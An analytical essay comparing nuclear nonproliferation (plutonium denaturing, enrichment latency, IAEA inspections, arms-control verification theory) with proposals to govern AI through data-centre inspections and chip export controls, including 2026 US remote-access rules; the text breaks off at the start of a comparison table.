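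The idea of denaturing caused some public misunderstanding, partly because the technical facts were secret. On 9 April 1946 the Department of State released a statement by twelve scientists from the wartime bomb project, including Oppenheimer and Hans Bethe. They estimated that building a separation plant and processing enough material for a significant number of bombs would take between one and three years. If the plant already existed, the delay might be only some months. In some cases denaturing would weaken the bomb without ruling it out. The scientists expected denaturing to help, but only as one part of a system of control.

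Plutonium turned out to be harder to spoil for weapons use than the board had hoped. The US Congress's former Office of Technology Assessment defined weapon-grade plutonium as typically containing 6 per cent or less of plutonium-240 and plutonium-242, and reactor-grade as containing at least 20 per cent. In 1977 the US government disclosed that it had exploded a bomb made with reactor-grade plutonium in 1962. That test is limited evidence, because the government used a looser definition of reactor-grade in 1962 and has not published the exact mixture. But in 1997 the US Department of Energy concluded that even a simple first-generation design using reactor-grade plutonium would reliably yield one or a few kilotons. The Hiroshima bomb yielded about 15 kilotons. The IAEA's significant quantity of 8 kilograms also applies to reactor-grade plutonium.

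An operator can also avoid the problem by removing fuel from the reactor early, before much plutonium-240 has formed. Inspectors can look for frequent refuelling, since it wastes fuel and, in most reactors, interrupts the electricity supply.

Diluting uranium has worked better. Uranium at 4.5 per cent cannot make a bomb, and the IAEA relies on dilution when it sets the boundary between low and high enrichment at 20 per cent. But the table above shows that a plant has done 92 per cent of the enrichment work for a bomb by the time it reaches that boundary. Some designers of new reactors want fuel just below it, and an article in *Science* argued that such fuel could produce a nuclear explosion. The American Nuclear Society's *Open Letter to Science* objected to the article's assumptions and its use of Manhattan Project-era formulas, and called the discussion "imprudent and largely meaningless".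 The society deferred to the US nuclear weapons agency on the technical question, so its letter does not settle whether the boundary is in the right place.

Denaturing, the closest nuclear analogue to proposed chips that can run AI models but cannot train them, did not work for plutonium.

### Having the ability without the bomb

Nuclear latency is the ability to make a bomb fairly quickly without having made one. Civilian nuclear work can give a country this ability whether or not its government wants weapons.

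Japan has both dangerous steps, enrichment and reprocessing. Its government reported holding about 44.5 tonnes of separated plutonium at the end of 2023, about 8.6 tonnes in Japan and the rest in Britain and France. The stock in Japan alone was more than a thousand significant quantities. Japan's enrichment plant at Rokkasho is small by commercial standards. According to the World Nuclear Association, the operator has installed about 75,000 units a year of newer capacity since 2012, out of a planned 1.5 million. Those 75,000 units are about half of what one large reactor needs each year, but would be enough to produce 14 significant quantities a year from natural uranium.

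Few governments treat Japan as an emergency. Inspectors have wide access there, and the country depends on the United States for its defence. Montgomery's *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* lists Japan with Sweden, Switzerland, Australia and West Germany as countries that explored nuclear weapons and went no further, apparently for lack of a clear motive. The equipment at Rokkasho could serve a weapons programme, so confidence that Japan won't build weapons depends on its government's intentions and on inspections.

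Iran has had less plutonium and has been trusted less. Its centrifuge programme began in secret in 1987, with blueprints and parts from the network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had copied designs from the European company Urenco. Opponents of the Iranian government exposed the programme in 2002. Iran suspended enrichment in 2003 and resumed it in 2006. It has always described the work as peaceful. A 2015 agreement with six powers limited enrichment to 3.67 per cent uranium-235 and the stockpile to 300 kilograms. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and in 2021 Iran began enriching to 60 per cent, a level no power reactor needs.

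The EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) gives the agency's last estimate of that stockpile, 440.9 kilograms on 13 June 2025. By the arithmetic above, this is enough for ten significant quantities once enriched to 90 per cent. That enrichment would take about 1,200 more units of work, less than 1 per cent of what goes into a year's fuel for a large reactor. A hundred centrifuges, each doing five units a year, could finish the first significant quantity in about twelve weeks.

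On the day of that estimate, Israel began a twelve-day bombing campaign, which the United States joined. It destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants. Iran had declared another plant, at Isfahan, the day before, and the IAEA had planned to inspect it on the morning the bombing started. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that inspectors had still not seen the plant or its design plans by 13 November 2026. They did not know exactly where it was or whether it held nuclear material, and Iran had not let them return to any of the bombed sites. Diplomats believed the plant was in a tunnel network that the bombers had targeted.

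The IAEA cannot establish how much of Iran's 60 per cent enriched uranium remains, or where it is. In mid-November the United States, Britain, France and Germany demanded that Iran restore inspectors' access, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (2026). Bombing destroyed much of Iran's capacity to enrich, but the end of inspections has made it harder for outsiders to judge how close Iran is to a bomb. Enriching the 60 per cent uranium to weapons grade takes so little further work that one small hidden plant could be enough.

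### Can any state build a centrifuge?

Export controls are based on the assumption that states without centrifuge technology need to buy it. R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a former State Department adviser, argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) that this stopped being true decades ago. He says nearly any state can make a basic 1960s centrifuge without foreign help or any material that export controls could block. His evidence comes from the history of centrifuge work in twenty countries and from formerly secret American and British studies. If he is right, governments can no longer withhold the means to make nuclear weapons, so they have to work on why states want them.

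The old studies support him. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* presents one by Union Carbide, a contractor to the US atomic energy programme. It concluded that a small secret plant, able to make enough uranium for a few weapons, "would not be too difficult" to build. The company also thought a less developed country would need outside help to build one quickly. Kemp describes a Union Carbide team of no more than 15 people that made rapid progress with centrifuges in 15 months.

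*Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes Kemp's estimate that by 2014 a plant enriching enough uranium for one bomb a year might cost as little as $20 million. The plant would fit in a school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator. The power figure is plausible, since modern centrifuges use about 50 kilowatt-hours per unit of separative work, and 5,400 units a year would need only about 30 kilowatts on average.

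Montgomery, a political scientist, doubts that access to a technology is enough to use it. Engineers learn much of what they know through practice, and blueprints don't include it. Khan's customers are his main example. Khan stole a design that Urenco had already abandoned, the plans were incomplete, and nobody explained to the buyers why the parts had the dimensions they did. Libya never got a working programme. Because every customer used the same parts, Western intelligence agencies could follow the trade, and in 2003 they intercepted a ship carrying parts to Libya. Montgomery concludes that the spread of this technology slowed proliferation.

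The Khan story weakens Kemp's case less than it seems. Montgomery himself cites Kemp's estimate that Pakistan needed six years to complete its version of the stolen machine, while countries that built simpler machines on their own took two years on average. The buyers did badly because they tried to save time with a complicated design. Export controls and intelligence work caught states that bought abroad, but might never detect one that built a simple machine at home.

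Montgomery's point about organisation is harder to answer. Making and running thousands of centrifuges is harder than designing one good one. Simple early centrifuges each did roughly one unit of separative work a year or less, so a bomb a year would take more than 5,000 of them, all spinning reliably. Kemp partly agrees. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, he said that a state still has to know how to run a research programme, and that Libya and possibly Iraq had failed because they did not. He expects this requirement to stop only a small subset of future attempts.

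The two sides also differ on whether outsiders could find a secret plant. Wood, Glaser and Kemp estimate that a centrifuge plant uses about 160 watts per square metre, similar to a restaurant kitchen, compared with 10,000 for a diffusion plant. They say that infrared cameras cannot pick out such a plant and that leaks of uranium gas are undetectable beyond a few kilometres. Montgomery replies that heat probably helped analysts identify a secret North Korean plant at Kangson. Both can be right if heat helps confirm a suspicion about a particular building but is little help to an agency that doesn't know where to look.

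Jenkins notes in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that American experts have argued since 1945 over whether to restrict the supply of technology or reduce the demand for weapons. On the evidence, supply controls can still delay states that are in a hurry or badly organised, but a competent and patient state could probably get round them.

### How much separation there was

Enrichment and reprocessing were fairly easy to separate from generating electricity, but much harder to separate from making bombs. A government that wants its own enrichment plant can give a plausible civilian reason for it without adding much to the cost of electricity. Enrichment accounts for about 5 per cent of the cost of nuclear electricity, so Wood and colleagues estimate that even if a national plant charged three times the market price, the electricity would cost less than 10 per cent more.

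An enrichment plant can produce either reactor fuel or weapons material, depending on how far its operator enriches the uranium. The line is somewhat clearer for plutonium because it lies at reprocessing, but denaturing does not make plutonium safe once a plant has extracted it.

Most states that could have moved from civilian nuclear work to weapons have not done so. Kemp told MIT News that countries such as Italy and Sweden developed centrifuges but stopped short of weapons, probably because they valued good relations with the rest of the world more. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* argues that a civilian programme gives a state more technical ability but also makes a parallel weapons programme easier to detect. It also makes sanctions more damaging, because the state's reactors need foreign fuel and parts. The technical division between reactors and enrichment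 plants helps, but the restraint comes from politics and trade.

The 1946 board's plan would have made the line much sharper, because the existence of a national enrichment plant at Isfahan would by itself have proved a violation. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a state run such a plant for peaceful purposes if it accepts safeguards, so inspectors have to get inside and measure what the plant is making.

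## Why did states accept inspectors in nuclear plants, and would they accept them in data centres?

Inspectors at an enrichment plant learn how the machines work and how much the plant can make, and they could pass this on to their own governments. In 1967, during the negotiations for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use inspectors to steal the secrets of Western nuclear industries, but West Germany accepted inspections anyway. In *Dual Use Deception*, the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe (2023) examine why states accept inspectors for some technologies and refuse them for others.

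Their explanation depends on two properties of a technology. The first, distinguishability, is how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use. A battleship looks nothing like a cargo ship, but a military drone may look just like a civilian one. Inspectors have to look more closely when the two uses are harder to tell apart, or when someone can convert one into the other faster.

Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Wide use makes inspection riskier, because an inspector can learn about things the agreement doesn't cover, such as other weapons that rely on the same technology or are in the same building.

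Vaynman and Volpe applied this to 24 technologies that states have used as weapons, or to carry them, since about 1760. Some changed enough over time to count more than once, which gave 29 episodes. The table shows where the episodes fell.

| | Narrow use | Wide use |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Best prospects for agreement. 2 episodes: long-range rockets since 1970, early satellites | Inspection gives a lot away, but states need little of it. 16 episodes, including warships, aircraft and tanks |
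| **Hard to tell apart** | States need close inspection and can usually afford it. 6 episodes, including nuclear and chemical technology | The "dead zone", where states need close inspection and can't afford it. 5 episodes: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953, space technology since 1970 |

### What an inspector learns from a nuclear plant

Vaynman and Volpe rate civilian and military nuclear technology as hard to tell apart, since the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material. An American official said in 1967 that other countries could often find a nuclear plant by themselves, but that what went on inside was "usually impossible to determine without inspection".

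They also rate nuclear technology as having few uses. After seven decades the fuel cycle still produces electricity, explosives and radioactive isotopes for uses such as medicine, and nuclear plants usually stand apart from other industry and from ordinary military bases. An inspector who saw everything in a nuclear plant would learn very little about the country's tanks or aircraft. The West German officials complained about the risk to nuclear trade secrets and mentioned no risk to the rest of their defences. They also thought inspections would give the Soviet Union less reason to attack, by showing that West Germany wasn't secretly building a bomb. To ease the worry about industrial espionage, President Lyndon Johnson offered to open peaceful American nuclear plants to the IAEA as well.

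Inspection does reveal one militarily useful thing, how to attack the nuclear plants. Vaynman and Volpe consider that risk manageable, but it probably looks larger to Iran since the bombing of 2025.

### Where inspection cost too much

Between 1978 and 1989 the United States and the Soviet Union held three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons, and all three failed. The Soviet side wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. The Americans insisted that the Shuttle was civilian but struggled to prove it. Inspections might have helped, but by then both armed forces depended on satellites for surveillance and other work, and the Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that inspections could disclose too much. Yet the same two governments had signed an agreement on long-range missiles in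 June 1979.

Missile limits had once been just as difficult to agree on. A proposed freeze failed in 1964, partly because the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for space flights and warheads. By the early 1970s its missiles were in underground silos, while its space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known pads. American negotiators stopped asking for inspections. Vaynman and Volpe say that this change mattered more than better spy satellites, but Vaynman had earlier written, with Andrew Coe, that better satellites made a missile agreement possible. If the satellites mattered more, better sensors might be enough for governments to agree on AI limits; otherwise, AI companies might first have to build military and civilian systems differently.

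Biotechnology is a closer comparison for AI. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the weapons but includes no inspections. The Soviet Union violated it, and other states found this hard to detect. Later talks on adding inspections failed. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), the American drug industry lobbied against inspections in the 1990s to protect its trade secrets.

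The chemical industry was just as widespread, but the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 sends inspectors into chemical plants. Vaynman and Volpe think the difference is that the chemical industry was old, already heavily regulated, and had few secrets that would help a competitor. Biotechnology companies were still making the discoveries they wanted to protect. Frontier AI companies are much more like biotechnology companies.

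The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a state demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspected site, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that no state has ever used this right.

The theory fits these cases well, but the evidence for it is thinner than the total of 29 episodes suggests, because only five fall in the dead zone. One of the five is motor vehicles, which states had no obvious reason to limit by treaty. Another is biotechnology, where states did sign a treaty, and Vaynman and Volpe count its poor record as moderate support. A favourable position also does not guarantee agreement, since three of the six episodes in the nuclear group produced none. Politics can also end an agreement that is easy to verify. New START, the last treaty that let the United States and Russia check each other's strategic nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026 (Rakotoarimanga 2026,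 *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification*).

### How much monitoring is enough, and how much is too much

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, put the problem into a mathematical model. One state might secretly build a new weapon, and another wants to prevent it. An agreement would save both of them the cost of an arms race or a war, and some of the saving can go to the first state as a reward for complying. Leaving out the discount for future gains, the first state will comply if:

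(λ + τ × (1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort produces the weapon in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitoring catches an effort that hasn't yet succeeded. S is the value the agreement saves, G is what the state would gain by having the weapon, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the expected loss to a state that cheats, and the right side is its expected gain.

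Suppose λ is 10 per cent, S is 20, G is 60 and k is 1. The cheat expects to gain 5, so monitoring has to catch about 17 per cent of unsuccessful efforts. If the weapon is worth twice as much, so G is 120, the expected gain is 11 and monitoring has to catch 50 per cent.

A more decisive weapon therefore needs closer monitoring. But close monitoring may also show the other side where to attack or how to win the arms race, so the monitored state can safely allow only so much. An agreement is possible only if the monitoring one state needs for reassurance is no more than the other can safely allow. Coe and Vaynman show that if monitoring revealed only whether a state was complying, the two states could always reach a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat.

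Iraq is their clearest example of monitoring that revealed too much. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Saddam Hussein's palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The office that had concealed the programmes was also in charge of his personal security, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. The United States took his obstruction as evidence that he still had weapons, and invaded in 2003.

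In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union solved a similar problem. American negotiators proposed inspecting any missile site at any time, then realised that they couldn't accept this at home. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles relied instead on narrower inspections. At a Soviet factory that still made permitted missiles, a sensor at the exit could show whether a missile was of the banned type without revealing the details of the others. Thirty American inspectors lived beside the factory, at Votkinsk, for thirteen years, according to Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*

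The model also gives a reason to inspect enrichment and reprocessing plants instead of looking for bomb-making. Those plants are few, whereas turning fissile material into a weapon is quick, small-scale work that a state could do at any of its military bases. Inspectors who searched every base would learn a great deal about the state's armed forces. The 2015 agreement with Iran followed this logic. Inspectors monitored the reactors and centrifuge plants closely, but not the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested high explosives.

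### Where data centres fit

Vaynman and Volpe did not include AI chips or data centres in their data. They left out components such as microprocessors, and general means of production, because these are not weapons. In an appendix they give quick, illustrative ratings of some excluded technologies, and they rate both semiconductors and high-performance computers as hard to distinguish and widely used. They caution against treating such cases as evidence, because states have had little reason to limit these technologies.

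Their article ends by predicting "insurmountable challenges" for international control of AI. They expect military AI systems to look like civilian ones, with any sign of their purpose hidden in the code. Inspectors would need access to a system's inner workings, and governments would refuse because so many other military and commercial products use the same methods. They suggest agreeing on what states may do with AI instead of what they may possess. The drawback is that other states could respond only after the harm was done.

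The prediction is about military AI in general. Data centres are easier to inspect in some ways, because they are large buildings that use a lot of electricity, and only a few are big enough for the largest training runs. But the same chips can train a chatbot or a cyber weapon, and a cloud data centre's customers may include banks, hospitals and the armed forces. On this evidence, data centres are now in the dead zone.

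Governments could make inspections of data centres easier to accept by keeping AI chips away from other work, which would reduce what inspectors might see by accident. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes proposals to keep AI data centres off sensitive military sites and to build them for AI work alone, and rates this as highly feasible within one or two years. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes further by requiring states to move their AI chips into declared sites. Such rules would reduce the flexibility that data-centre builders want.

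Separate buildings would solve only part of the problem. An inspector in a dedicated AI data centre would no longer see the air force's computers, but could still learn how a leading company trains its models. Those methods are valuable across the economy and the armed forces, whereas centrifuge designs are useful mainly for enriching uranium. An inspector might also copy the models' weights.

Vaynman and Volpe have since proposed making military AI easier to recognise. In their chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), they call for an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would enforce common standards, such as distinct hardware or watermarks that outsiders can check. Companies would join to win government contracts and keep access to markets. This might help with openly declared military systems,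 but it would do less about a commercial model that is dangerous in the wrong hands, or a state that ran its military work on civilian chips.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires inspectors to judge only whether nuclear material is where it should be, not whether a government is peaceful. An AI agreement might similarly have inspectors check only whether a training run exceeded a certain size. This would make their job easier, but a run of permitted size could still produce something dangerous.

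### Separating the answer from the secrets

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) tests the idea on an imagined agreement that requires the United States and China to declare any training run above a set size and allow it to be monitored. Daley, the chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, assumes that both governments want to avoid being surprised by the other. A government that expected a small lead in AI to become permanent would have little reason to join. Coe and Vaynman's model suggests that the other side would have to offer it something very valuable in return.

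One of Daley's three warnings is that information about compliance comes mixed with secrets. To check the size of a training run, a monitor might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. The answers would also reveal how quickly the country could assemble computing power and which sites do national security work. Daley argues that monitoring needs "filterability", meaning that the inspected state must be able to confirm for itself what the monitors collected, kept and passed on.

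Another warning is that better analysis also makes spying easier. Even a record showing only which runs complied could reveal how often a laboratory experiments, especially when combined with satellite images and power data. A rival could store the record and analyse it years later with stronger AI. Vaynman had already argued in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) that better monitoring doesn't always make arms control easier.

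Politicians decide how much doubt about compliance is acceptable. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists did not set either number. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests, which were the kind that would have needed inspections.

Daley thinks these problems make one another worse. A state that fears spying restricts access, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Opponents of the agreement then demand closer inspection, which increases the fear of spying.

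One reply is that new technology could let monitors check compliance without seeing the secrets, much as the sensor at Votkinsk did. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) forecasts that, even on pessimistic assumptions, governments could verify that data centres were following AI rules within a few years if they made a serious effort. One of its schemes would need purpose-built monitoring hardware inside the data centres.

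So far the demonstrations are small. Daley cites work that measured and reduced the information leaked in six limited verification tasks, but says this doesn't show that a whole monitoring system could keep secrets from a hostile state. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would record the data entering and leaving a group of AI chips in a way both sides could trust. The device is still a schematic design, and it isn't meant to find hidden chips. Monitoring at Votkinsk was also easier, because the sensor only had to recognise a particular kind of missile.

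Coe and Vaynman suggest another way to protect secrets: a neutral inspectorate that reports only whether a state is complying. It would work only if both sides trusted it and neither could infiltrate it. Staffing one for AI would be difficult. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of international nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, and that of senior engineers in frontier AI at $500,000 to $3 million. An inspector who left for a better-paid job at an AI company could bring it a rival's secrets.

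Daley recommends that governments, companies and independent scientists start testing monitoring methods together now, before negotiations begin, to find out what the methods detect and what information they leak. A precedent is the group of scientists who spent two decades developing and testing ideas later used to verify the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty.

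## Are AI chips the counterpart of fissile material?

Governments that cannot get inspectors into data centres may still be able to control the chips that go into them. Somebody has to make, ship and install every chip, so supporters of this approach compare chips with the materials and machines used to make a nuclear bomb.

Sastry and colleagues compare training a model with enriching uranium, so that a chip corresponds to a centrifuge, a data centre to an enrichment plant, and data to the material passing through. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, instead compare chips with the bomb material itself, and want "to treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". The choice matters because inspectors account for uranium by the kilogram wherever it goes, but with centrifuges they also have to know what the machines are making.

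### The case for the comparison

Sastry and colleagues compare training AI models with enriching uranium. Enrichment plants produce low- or high-enriched uranium, and developers use chips to train models of low or high capability. Both processes are slow and expensive, and outsiders might be able to monitor them. They think chips are the easiest ingredient of AI to govern, because anyone can copy data, algorithms or a finished model, but a supplier can withhold chips. Officials can also count chips, and thousands of them in one place use a noticeable amount of electricity.

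Hendrycks and colleagues add that the compute used to create a model predicts its ability. They cite a correlation of over 95 per cent between that compute and scores on standard tests, and compare this to the way the quantity of fissile material affects the size of an explosion. They mainly want to keep chips from terrorists and small hostile states, and expect the great powers to restrain one another by threatening sabotage.

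Under this scheme, a seller would need a licence that named the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer. Officers would use visits to data centres and tamper-evident cameras to check that the chips were still there. Owners would have to prove that they had scrapped any chip they wrote off. The IAEA already uses declarations, visits and cameras in much the same way.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Those that borrow from nonproliferation focus on the chip supply chain, which they treat as the counterpart of fissile material. Hatz thinks the comparison can be useful even where it fails, because it can show that a nuclear policy would not work for AI.

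### Who can make the chips

Factories make the most advanced chips by printing tiny circuit patterns on silicon with extreme ultraviolet light. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that do this. TSMC in Taiwan uses them to make most of the world's advanced chips, and Nvidia dominates chip design. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) accepts that the supply chain is this concentrated, though it opposes the nuclear comparison. Nuclear supply is less concentrated. Sastry and colleagues note that between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the nuclear-related goods that supplier countries restrict.

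The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department agency that licenses exports, uses this bottleneck. When a factory makes an advanced chip for a designer the bureau has not approved, the bureau presumes that it is a restricted data-centre chip unless the factory shows otherwise. In November 2026 the bureau removed some of the ways to rebut this presumption, depending on where the designer has its headquarters, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

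Finished chips are concentrated too. According to 2025 figures from the research group Epoch AI, cited in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026), about three quarters of the world's GPU-cluster performance is in the United States and about 15 per cent is in China.

The AI Frontiers contributors expect the concentration in chip manufacturing to be temporary, because Chinese companies have strong reasons to catch up and slightly less advanced expertise is already spreading. They are probably right in the long run, but for now chip-making is harder to copy than enrichment. Union Carbide needed only about 15 people to make rapid progress with centrifuges, and no team of that size could reproduce ASML's machines.

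### The case against

According to an AI Frontiers article, nuclear technology has few uses besides weapons and electricity, and it supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. AI is useful in nearly every industry, so restricting chips affects far more people than restricting centrifuges.

But many people can use a technology even if few own the equipment. Most countries with reactors buy their fuel, and most users of AI send their questions to somebody else's data centre. Gomes cites a 2024 count in which only 39 countries had public cloud data centres, and only 30 of those had GPUs. AI customers are more exposed to a cutoff than buyers of reactor fuel, because a delivery of fuel keeps a reactor running for a year or more, while a cloud company can cut off a customer the same day.

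The contributors also argue that AI has no input that governments can fully withhold. They describe the nuclear system as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something nobody else can get without them. They contrast chips with plutonium and enriched uranium, which they call specialised minerals. This contrast overrates nuclear controls, because plutonium comes from reactors, natural uranium is fairly common, and Kemp argues that nearly any state could build the centrifuges to enrich it.

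Smuggling is better evidence for their view. According to Gomes, by December 2025 the US Justice Department had broken up a network that used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips in about seven months. At roughly $30,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips. Running together at a quarter of their peak speed, they would need about two and a half years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in the 2023 executive order. Smuggling on that scale could not support the largest training runs, but it could supply plenty of chips for smaller ones or for running existing models.

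Their last objection concerns strategic value. A state either has a nuclear weapon or does not, and even a crude one changes how other states treat it, whereas a slightly better AI model is only slightly more useful. A chain reaction also needs a minimum mass of uranium, which gives the IAEA a natural basis for its significant quantity, but there is no such minimum for chips.

The contributors accept that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, could give whoever built it a lasting lead. A narrower danger might also arrive fairly suddenly, for instance when a model first becomes good enough to guide a novice through making a pathogen. But officials would have to discover this by testing the model, because they could not learn it by counting chips.

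### How a chip differs from a kilogram of uranium

A bomb uses up its uranium, but a chip can be reused after each training run. The number of chips a state owns therefore limits how fast it can compute, not how much it can compute in total. Performing 10²⁶ FLOP would take 100,000 H800 chips six to seven weeks and 10,000 of them about 15 months. To define a significant quantity of chips, an agency would also have to specify a period of time.

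Chips resemble centrifuges in this respect, as Sastry and colleagues suggest. But the same chips also run the finished model, as if one machine were both the centrifuge and the reactor. A state that enriches uranium can sell fuel to another country and keep the centrifuges, but a country that wants to run AI models at home needs the chips, which it could also use for training.

Chips also emit no radiation, so customs officers cannot find them with the detectors they use for nuclear material. Each chip can carry a serial number, but that helps only while somebody keeps honest records. Swabs from a centrifuge hall can reveal past enrichment, but a chip that trained a tool for attacking power grids looks the same afterwards as one that answered customer-service questions, unless its designers gave it a way to record its work.

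Chips are easier to control than uranium in other ways. Inspectors could count them individually, as they count fuel assemblies at a reactor, whereas with uranium powder they have to estimate how much has stuck to the pipes. A smuggled chip also becomes outdated within a few years, while Iran's uranium enriched to 60 per cent will stay usable for millions of years unless somebody dilutes it. A state that loses its chip suppliers therefore gradually falls behind states that can still buy new chips.

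Hendrycks and colleagues write that satellites can easily detect undeclared data centres. That is plausible for a site with 100,000 chips, which draws well over 100 megawatts. The 5,000 smuggled chips would need only about 7 megawatts, no more than many factories use.

### Copying the product

Each bomb needs its own fissile material, so a state has to enrich more uranium or separate more plutonium to make another. A developer that has trained one model can copy it for almost nothing. A model with a trillion one-byte weights is a one-terabyte file, which fits on a pocket-sized drive and takes a little over two hours to send over a one-gigabit connection. Two servers, each with eight H200 chips, together have enough memory to run the model, even if training it took 100,000 chips.

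Sastry and colleagues see a significant limit to their own comparison between AI chips and fissile material. A person of moderate expertise who has a copy of a model's weights can skip the expensive training, but a thief with a stolen bomb design still needs the fissile material. This is one reason why leaks of nuclear information have often not been enough to produce a weapon. Klyman and Piliero add that other governments can fairly easily notice reactors, fuel and centrifuges crossing a border, but that almost nothing can stop a model from spreading once its developer has released it openly.

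Chips still limit how many copies of a model someone can run at once. Chip controls therefore hinder an army that wants a million copies working together more than a terrorist who needs one.

In January 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* also placed an export control on the unpublished weights of certain advanced models. The government never enforced this control and repealed it in November 2026.

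Many developers publish their weights on purpose. In 2024 Klyman and Piliero wrote that many models one generation behind the best were free to download. In late 2026 the best open-weight models are Chinese, and they trail the strongest commercial models by some months. Chip controls have not prevented this. Gomes gives the example of R1, which DeepSeek built under American export restrictions, released in January 2025, and presented as a rival to the leading commercial systems at a fraction of the cost.

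Competitors can also imitate a model without obtaining its weights by distillation, which means training another model on its answers. A company that sells a chatbot's answers is therefore also selling the data needed to imitate it, whereas nobody can work out how to build an enrichment plant from the electricity they buy.

Gomes lists possible remedies, including watermarks to help trace an imitation to its source and legal liability for whoever made the imitation, but acknowledges that watermarks cannot prevent misuse. An imitator still needs a stronger model to learn from and enough chips to train its own, so distillation is better for catching up than for taking the lead.

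### What the American chip rules cover

The United States does not yet treat chips like enriched uranium. In January the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) began judging each application for a licence to sell certain chips to China separately, instead of presuming that it would refuse. The policy covers chips with a "total processing performance" (TPP) below 21,000. TPP is the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 16,000.

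The H200 therefore qualifies, but the exporter has to meet several conditions. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), these include certifying that there is enough supply for American buyers, having a third party in the United States test the chips, and checking who will use them, including anyone who will use them remotely.

A limit on each chip's performance gives less protection than the 20 per cent line between low and high enrichment. No quantity of 4.5 per cent uranium will explode unless somebody enriches it further, but a developer can make up for weaker chips by using more of them. Doing so takes some extra electricity and wiring.

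Until November 2026 Chinese companies could also rent chips in other countries that they could not buy. The bureau had held since 2009 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) changed this on 19 November. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. That is about 750 H200 chips, which would take about 17 years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP at a quarter of their peak speed. The rule therefore also covers clusters far too small for the largest training runs.

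Morrison Foerster explains that the bureau adds together data centres that work as a single network, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work between linked sites. An operator also needs a licence if it takes on such a customer after buying the chips. Data centres that already had these customers have 90 days to get a licence (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). The bureau also requires licences for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of buyers passing chips on, but it exempts American companies that file monthly reports.

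Under the data-centre part of the rule, whether a licence is needed depends on who the customer is, not on how the chips are used. The bureau justifies the rule by the risk that advanced AI will help with weapons and cyberattacks. But if a Chinese hospital company rented 800 H200 chips to analyse X-rays, the data centre would need a licence, while an American company could rent the same chips to write malware without triggering the requirement. Officials judge applications case by case, so they may consider the purpose at that stage.

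The one exception based on purpose is for commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social networks use to choose what to show people. A data-centre operator that relies on this exception has to know what its customer is running, and the customer could load different software the next day. A customer's nationality is a crude proxy for danger, but a supplier can check it more easily than it can check what the customer is running.

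### Chips against the five tests

Chips do much better on the five tests as a way to control who trains the strongest models than as a way to control who uses existing models.

| Test | Training the strongest models | Using an existing model |
|---|---|---|
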